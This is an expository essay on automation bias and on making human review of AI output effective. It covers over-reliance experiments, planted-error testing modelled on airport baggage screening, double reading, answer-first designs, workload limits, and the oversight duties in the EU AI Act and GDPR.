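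*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports an Estonian experiment that also tested a warning. Students in their last year of secondary school received mathematical puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, and half of the suggestions were wrong. Students adopted the wrong suggestions 52% of the time. Those who had first read a short text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails adopted them no less often.

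Warnings seem to change what people say about AI more easily than how they use its output. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people. A warning lowered general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written article on people's reasoning.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes an experiment in which 93% of people who had been warned later said they had noticed errors in the AI's advice, compared with 82% of those who had not. This is some evidence that the warned group paid more attention. But people can also guess from a warning what answer the researchers expect, and the two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not differ significantly.

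### People who checked well

People caught most of the errors in one experiment that made checking easy. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to check facts, such as the location of a study, that an AI had extracted from three articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the AI's answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw only a language model's explanation of why the answer was right.

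Irons and colleagues report how often people judged an answer correctly and how often they accepted one. The catch rate follows from the difference. A rejected wrong answer counts towards accuracy but not acceptance, and an accepted wrong answer does the reverse, so with 30% of the answers wrong,

accuracy − acceptance = 0.3c − 0.3(1 − c)

where c is the catch rate. For the group with the full article, accuracy was 85.7% and acceptance 71.5%, which gives c ≈ 74%. The same figures also give the share of right answers that people rejected.

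| Evidence shown | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Average time for a correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 9% | 46 seconds |
| Three paragraphs | 81% | 16% | 33 seconds |
| AI explanation | 41% | 2% | 25 seconds |

The group with three paragraphs caught the most errors, partly because it rejected more answers, both right and wrong. Subtracting the third column from the second gives about 65 points for both that group and the group with the full article. The two groups were therefore about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the paragraphs saved time.

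People who saw only the AI's explanation missed most of the errors. They didn't have the article, so they had nothing to check the explanation against. The researchers had asked the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. The 41% therefore shows how persuasive such explanations can be, but not how many people would ignore the source if they had it.

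These catch rates are much higher than the share of testers who refused Anthropic's planted command, which was 13.6%. The participants knew that their job was to find wrong answers, and errors were common enough to keep them alert. The researchers also left out articles where a participant had not opened enough of the evidence, and replaced participants who did this repeatedly. The results therefore measure how well people check when they look at the evidence, and can't be used to estimate how many people would look.

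### Who looks and who defers

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded more directly whether people checked a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with the chatbot's answer. One question asked which South American country has the second-highest plant diversity after Brazil. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited.

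Some people always checked and others never did. The choice depended mostly on how much a person already trusted chatbots, not on the particular answer, which fits the findings about attitudes in *Bias in the Loop*. Such habits are a poor way to find errors, because people who trust chatbots will miss mistakes while sceptics spend time checking correct answers.

The study probably understates how many people never check the chatbot's answers. The researchers removed anyone who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes. They also removed some people who used neither the chatbot nor any other source and gave nearly identical ratings throughout. These exclusions make sense in a study of how people search, but they remove some of the people most likely to have approved answers without reading them. Participants also knew that the extension was recording them.

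People who consulted another AI to check an answer tended to be more accurate, but those who searched the web did not. Yazan and colleagues had deliberately chosen wrong answers that often came up in search results, so a participant who searched could find a website that gave the same wrong answer.

Participants also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was friendly than when it was neutral. Half of them got the friendly version, which used emojis and began every answer with "Amazing question!". Both versions gave the same facts, so deference explains the difference better than an inability to recognize wrong answers.

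The clearest evidence of deference comes from a simulated drone strike, which Scientific American also describes. Participants first decided whether images showed civilians or enemy combatants, and were mostly right. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, they usually changed their minds. They had already looked at the images, so a failure to look can't explain this, though some may have been unsure of what they had seen.

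Researchers can also find habits that go with poor checking by logging what people do on screen. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study of 77 people who worked with a chatbot that gave them plausible false information. Those who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs and skipped the step of understanding the task first. But a person can copy a paragraph after reading it carefully. The study itself, *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), leaves it to future research to track people's eyes and measure how long they examine an answer.

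None of these experiments tracked eye movements. Eye tracking would help distinguish people who never looked at the evidence from those who looked and still deferred to the AI, though it can't show whether someone understood what they saw.

### What people say about their own checking

In a University of Melbourne survey, 66% of employees who used AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. This counts people who have ever done so, not the share of outputs that nobody checked. Suppose every employee has used n outputs and fails to check each one with probability q. The share who have skipped the check at least once is then

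1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If n is 100, this reaches 66% when q is only about 1.1%. The survey result would also be 66% if two-thirds of employees never checked anything and the rest always did. In that case, about two-thirds of all outputs would go unchecked, assuming everyone used AI equally often.

*Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) reports that 91.6% of the university students it surveyed endorsed verifying AI output. This is compatible with the 66%, because a person can believe in checking, usually do it, and still skip it sometimes. Fewer students reported getting better at judging whether an answer was accurate. One student, who had accepted a wrong answer about tax law, concluded that judging AI output requires knowing the subject.

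People also mean different things by checking. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), 46% of students' comments described a way of verifying an answer. Of these, 70% involved another source, such as lecture slides, but 30% involved going back to the same chatbot, for example to repeat the question or ask how confident it was. Repeating the question can expose a guess, because the answer may change, but it won't reveal a mistake that the chatbot makes every time.

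## Changes to the process that make reviewers read

People who believe in checking AI output still sometimes skip it, partly because checking often takes more effort than it is worth to them. A simple calculation shows how large a penalty would change that, and why a much smaller penalty can be enough under some arrangements.

### When reading pays

Suppose that reading an item costs a reviewer k in time. A share p of items is defective, and a reviewer who reads a defective item notices the problem with chance d. The organisation re-checks a share q of the approved items and charges the reviewer a penalty F for each defect it finds. A reviewer who never reads expects to lose q·p·F per item. One who always reads expects to lose q·p·(1 − d)·F, plus the cost of reading. Reading therefore pays if

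q·p·d·F > k

If reading an item costs the reviewer $5, 2% of items are defective, a reader notices 80% of defects and the organisation re-checks 5% of items, then F, the penalty when a re-check finds a defect the reviewer approved, must exceed 5 / (0.05 × 0.02 × 0.8) = $6,250. Below that, skipping the reading costs the reviewer less on average. None of the five lawyers in the Lexos case had to pay that much.

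The penalty has to be so large because a re-check tests the reviewer only if the item is defective, and only one in 50 is, whereas a planted error tests the reviewer every time. If 5% of items carry planted errors and somebody scores all of them, the condition becomes 0.05·d·F > k, and a penalty of $125 is enough.

| Arrangement | Penalty needed | Extra reading cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| Re-check 5% of items | $6,250 | $0.25 |
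| Re-check every item | $313 | $5 |
| Have a second reader, who also catches 80% of defects, read every item | $391 | $5 |
| Plant errors in 5% of items | $125 | About $0.25 |

The table assumes that a second reading takes as much work as the first. It leaves out the work of inventing errors to plant and of removing the ones reviewers missed before the document goes out.

Re-checks become less effective as AI models improve. If only 0.5% of items are defective, the penalty needed with 5% re-checks rises to $25,000, while the penalty for missing a planted error stays at $125.

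Many reviewers would read without any penalty, out of conscience or interest in the work. Penalties also fall on careful people. A reviewer who reads everything but misses a fifth of the planted errors would pay a $125 fine on one item in every hundred. Scoring reviewers on many planted errors is fairer than fining them for each miss, because a score can distinguish someone who catches 80% from someone who catches 10%.

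### How airports test baggage screeners

Airports do this routinely. Screeners look at X-ray images of luggage for hours and almost never see a bomb, so software called threat image projection inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or explosive into the X-ray of a real bag. When the screener reports the threat, the software reveals that it was fake.

Many countries require airports to use threat image projection, which inserts fake threats into X-ray images of baggage. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that under EU rules, screeners at many airports who score below a minimum must take remedial training and pass a test before they return to work. At the European airport they studied, screeners detected 88% of the planted threats. If screeners rarely report a threat without looking, they must have inspected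 at least about 88% of those images. Anthropic's testers did far worse with the planted command.

Screeners may recognise some of the fakes, however. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 planted images. They judged 34% unrealistic, either because of a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, or because of an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Even if screeners had caught all of those, to score 88% overall they would still have had to catch (0.88 − 0.34) / 0.66, or about 82%, of the rest. The unrealistic images therefore can't account for most of the high score.

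Repetition may be a bigger problem. The airport showed each stored threat about 376 times a year on average, so experienced screeners could have learned to recognise some. Real smugglers may also hide things better than the software does. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of up to 95% among baggage screeners. That figure comes from a different test and isn't directly comparable, but it is a reason not to treat 88% as the catch rate for real weapons.

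If an office planted the same few errors in every batch, reviewers would learn to recognise them. A language model could supply new errors cheaply, but they might share a style that reviewers learn to spot. Reviewers should know that some items contain planted errors, but not which ones.

### What a perfect score proves

A reviewer who catches every planted error may still miss a good many real ones. If the true catch rate is c, the chance of catching n out of n planted errors is cⁿ. The lowest catch rate that would produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time is

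c = 0.05^(1/n)

If a reviewer catches all 20 of 20 planted errors, this shows with 95% confidence that their true catch rate is at least 86%. If they miss one, the minimum drops to about 78%. At the same confidence level, showing a catch rate of at least 95% takes 59 catches in a row, and showing at least 99% takes 299.

If 5% of items contain planted errors, a reviewer has to process 400 items to encounter 20 errors, and nearly 6,000 to encounter 299. Someone who approves coding agents' commands all day might review that many items in a few weeks. An audit partner who signs 30 opinions a year would never reach that number, so a firm would have to test partners on working papers instead of whole audits.

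### Why people miss rare errors

Planted errors may also make reviewers more attentive by making defects more common. In a laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues, cited in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when they are rare. This matters in breast screening, where few of the women screened have cancer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports a rate of only three or four in every 1,000 in North America.

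People who rarely find anything seem to stop searching sooner, and their attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues studied 60 people and attributed most of the missed targets to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026).

People miss more targets when targets are rare, and several obvious remedies have not solved this. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists experiments in which researchers delayed people's responses or showed them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at, and neither method solved the problem. Filming people improved their detection overall, but they still missed more targets when targets were rare. Disabling the "approve" button for ten seconds may therefore do little to help reviewers catch rare errors.

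Becker and colleagues had more success with planted targets. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among shapes like an L. In the ordinary version, 10% of 250 displays contained a T. The other version added 50 displays followed by feedback. About half of the students saw these scattered among the rest, and all 50 contained a T. The other students saw them in one block, where half of the displays contained a T. Both groups found more of the rare targets than in the ordinary version, with no clear increase in false alarms.

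In later experiments where students had to look for both T and O, planted Ts mainly helped them find Ts. Eye tracking showed that their eyes went more readily to shapes that resembled the planted target, but that they did not inspect more of the display. If reading works the same way, a lawyer tested only with invented cases might get better at spotting them without reading the argument any more closely. Planted errors should therefore include every kind of mistake the organisation worries about.

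Looking for a letter is much simpler than reading a brief, and the scattered targets raised the share of displays with a T from 10% to 25%. Planting errors in 5% of an office's items would raise the share with a defect only from 2% to about 7%, so the improvement could be smaller.

The same effect means that reviewers may get worse as AI gets better. Suppose a new model cuts the share of defective items from 2% to 0.5%, and reviewers, who now see fewer defects, catch 60% of them instead of 80%. The share of items with a missed defect still falls, from 0.4% to 0.2%, but it would have fallen to 0.1% if reviewers had kept catching 80%.

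### Two readers who don't see each other's answers

Many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. If each missed 30% of cancers independently, both would miss only 9%. But their misses are unlikely to be fully independent, because a cancer that is hard for one to see is usually hard for the other.

Becker and colleagues cite two laboratory studies that tested whether adding a second reader helps when targets are rare. The second reader reduced the extra misses in one study but not in the other, where the two people worked on the task together and may have relied on each other.

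A second reading costs as much as the first. In the earlier example, the first reader leaves defects in 0.4% of items. A second reader who independently catches 80% of those finds one in about every 313 items, so each defect found costs roughly $1,560 in reading time. That is worth paying to catch a missed cancer, but not a wrong page number.

Two reviewers can also give each other a reason to read if neither sees the other's answer and somebody compares the two. When one catches a defect, the comparison exposes the other for approving it, which is why the penalty needed in the table is only $391. But each reviewer has this reason to read only if the other one reads. If both approve everything unread, their answers always match, and their judgement looks consistent to their manager.

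Double reading can therefore lapse without anyone noticing, much as an audit partner and a quality reviewer can each assume that the other has read the file. Planting a few obvious errors would reveal the lapse, because if both reviewers approve one, probably neither has read the work.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

The process can also require reviewers to form their own opinion before they see the AI's answer. The blog post *In the AI Era, Reviewing Is Not Independent Judgment* argues that someone who starts from a fluent AI answer tends to check only whether it reads smoothly. A reviewer who has already written down an estimate can compare the AI's answer with it.

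Researchers call designs like this cognitive forcing functions. They come from medicine and aviation. In medicine, for example, a doctor may have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on the first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing functions. Participants answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, waited for it, or saw it only if they asked. These participants followed wrong recommendations less often than people who were simply given the recommendation with an explanation.

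The main comparison pooled the three designs, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from answering first. The benefit was greatest among people who enjoy demanding thought, who are probably not the people most likely to skip the reading. Participants preferred other designs to the ones that helped them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also warns that too much disruption can add to people's mental load and make them perform worse.

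People who answer first may still change their answer, as the simulated drone strike showed. An organisation can allow for this by keeping the first answer and sending disagreements to a third person, instead of letting the reviewer give way.

How much work it adds to record a judgment before seeing the AI's depends on the task. A teacher can write down a grade first, and a conference reviewer can score a paper before opening a generated critique, because both should read the work anyway. For a lawyer, writing a whole brief to check one would remove the reason for using AI. The lawyer could instead predict the three strongest cases before reading the brief, which might take a few minutes and would at least show whether the lawyer knew the subject.

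Answer-first designs also produce evidence of whether reviewers read. If a reviewer's first answers are unrelated to the right ones, the reviewer is either guessing or unable to do the job. Reviewers who avoid the effort by typing the same answer every time are easy to detect, but those who ask another chatbot are harder to catch.

### Limiting the workload

None of these measures will work if reviewers don't have time to read, as the team at Wells Fargo found when it tried. Limiting the number of items per person removes lack of time as an excuse. It also lowers k, what a reviewer gives up by reading, because a reviewer who can't move on to the next item gains less by rushing through this one.

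A workload limit can be expensive. Spending five minutes on each of Stephan's documents at GMAC would have required five full-time signers instead of one. A bank could have reduced that cost by limiting careful review to affidavits and letting staff process routine papers faster, as long as nobody had to swear that they had reviewed those papers.

The direct evidence for limiting the length of review sessions is weak. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, which suggests that shorter sessions might help, but fatigue may not be the only cause of the decline.

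Workload limits are also easy to abandon when business is good. Marcum kept taking new SPAC clients after a partner warned its leaders about overwork. A limit is more likely to last if somebody outside the company can see the workload and object. Even then, a reviewer with plenty of time can still approve work without reading it.

### Naming the person responsible

American audit firms must file a form that publicly names the partner in charge of each public-company audit. This is meant to make partners more careful, because a bad audit can then damage their own reputation as well as the firm's. In the formula, naming the partner raises F but doesn't change q, the chance that somebody re-checks the work.

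The 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues supports the idea, since people who felt accountable checked more. But the worst audit cases are a reason not to rely on it. The owner of BF Borgers had staff invent reviews even though the firm carried his name. Many of his clients came for the low fees, so a reputation for careful work may have mattered little to his income. However, a few notorious cases can't show how many other partners became more careful.

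Names are more clearly useful to investigators. Reporters and homeowners' lawyers could identify robo-signers because the same names appeared on thousands of documents. A public list of partners lets anyone count how many audits each one leads, and a partner with 75 clients deserves scrutiny.

Filing a name takes very little effort, so it can easily become a formality. Medical departments that automatically list a senior colleague on every paper gain little accountability by doing so. A name is better evidence of responsibility if the person can refuse to sign and sometimes does.

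### The signature at the top of the form

Moving a signature would be even easier. In 2012 Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman reported that people were more honest if they signed a statement at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom. In one of their experiments the statement began, "I declare that I carefully examined this return". They argued that signing first makes people think about ethics before they have a chance to cheat.

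Other researchers cited the paper hundreds of times, and governments tried to use the finding. But the two laboratory experiments had only 161 participants in total. The third study appeared much stronger, with 13,488 customers of a car insurance company who reported how far they had driven. Those who signed at the top reported about 10% more miles, which looked like greater honesty because higher mileage could raise their premiums.

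The original researchers and two colleagues later repeated the work in six studies with 5,794 people (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020, *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*). One study, with 1,235 participants, closely repeated the first laboratory experiment. None of the six showed that signing first made people more honest.

Kristal and colleagues also noticed that in the insurance data, before the experiment began, the average car in one group had about 15,000 more miles on its odometer than the average car in the other. Random assignment should have made the groups nearly equal. The researchers suggested that the assignment had gone wrong, and published the data.

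In August 2021 Data Colada, a blog that examines research data, published strong evidence that somebody had fabricated the figures. In the data, as many customers had driven 40,000 miles as had driven 10,000 or 500, and none had driven more than 50,000. People usually round large numbers, but the new odometer readings showed no rounding. Half of the original readings for customers' first cars were in a different font from the rest, and each seemed to be a copy of another customer's reading with a random number added.

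The data could not show who did it. The journal retracted the paper that September, according to Nina Mazar's statement on Many Co-Authors, a site where researchers describe their part in joint papers.

In 2011 Mazar examined the insurance file and noticed that the result ran in the opposite direction from the paper's prediction. The colleague who had sent the file replied that he had accidentally switched the labels, and she corrected them. She had read the data closely enough to find a real discrepancy, but she still missed the fabrication. Publishing the file let outsiders with more time and suspicion find it.

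The failed replications show that moving a signature from the bottom to the top doesn't help, which leaves open whether signing helps at all, though two experiments also found no difference between signing at the bottom and not signing. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports that a written promise to behave honestly may reduce dishonesty slightly. That is some support for certificates, but a small effect on people who see an oath once in an experiment may not last when people sign one every day at work.

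### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in education, asylum cases and criminal proceedings. Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it, and to enable them to stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

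These duties do not apply yet. In 2026 the European Union amended the Act so that the duties start on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Systems introduced before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a company can't exempt a high-risk system from the rules by adding a person to sign off on its output. The guidelines treat human involvement as one of the duties for such a system.

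Neither article requires proof that the person read anything. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) worry that suppliers will meet their duty on automation bias merely by telling users that the bias exists. The experiments on warnings suggest that such a notice would do little. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that suppliers should have to find out whether their measures work, because the Act calls for effective oversight. They also point out that the Act mentions automation bias only in the supplier's duties, although the user's organisation controls causes such as workload and training.

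Enforcement will be hard because a single bad decision rarely proves automation bias, and people may disagree about what the right decision was on questions such as fairness in hiring. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might look for suspiciously short gaps between time-stamps. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes setting a clear standard for effective oversight as an unsolved problem.

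Users must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That may be too short, since Deloitte's logs went back only six months when it investigated the backdating in Canada. The logs may also record what the AI did but not how long anyone spent reading its output.

The Act is more specific about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law considers this disproportionate for police, border, migration or asylum work. This makes double reading a legal requirement, with the same weakness if both people trust the machine or each other.

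### What data protection law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation that wants to avoid the restriction needs a person to take a real part in the decision. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* describes guidance from July 2025 under which human assessors should consider all relevant factors, not only those the algorithm used.

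Britain has replaced its version of Article 22 with more permissive rules. Erskine-Fox says in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and generally allow automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. A decision still counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement".

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, explained that phrase in draft guidance. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says the reviewer should understand the system, consider the data behind the decision, and have the authority to change the outcome before it affects anyone. This should happen for every decision, because spot checks leave the unchecked decisions with no human involvement.

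The batch denials by Cigna's doctors would probably fail this test. A British insurer that worked the same way would then be making solely automated decisions, which the law restricts more tightly when they rely on health data. The insurer could still use the software if it met the legal conditions, but the doctors' signatures wouldn't exempt it from them.

The British guidance comes closest to calling for evidence of reading, because it tells organisations to record how the person was involved. But a ticked box might satisfy a lenient inspector. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, makes the more useful suggestion of logging every decision that a reviewer overrode, along with the reasons. Several hundred decisions without an override would then prompt questions, although reviewers who know that managers count overrides could reject a few items at random.

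The ICO (2026), in its assessment of the draft guidance, cites evidence that organisations do not yet apply the standard consistently. An inspector could learn more about whether reviewers read the output from each reviewer's planted-error scores than from a list of approvals, but neither the two AI Act articles nor the British draft requires anyone to collect those scores.
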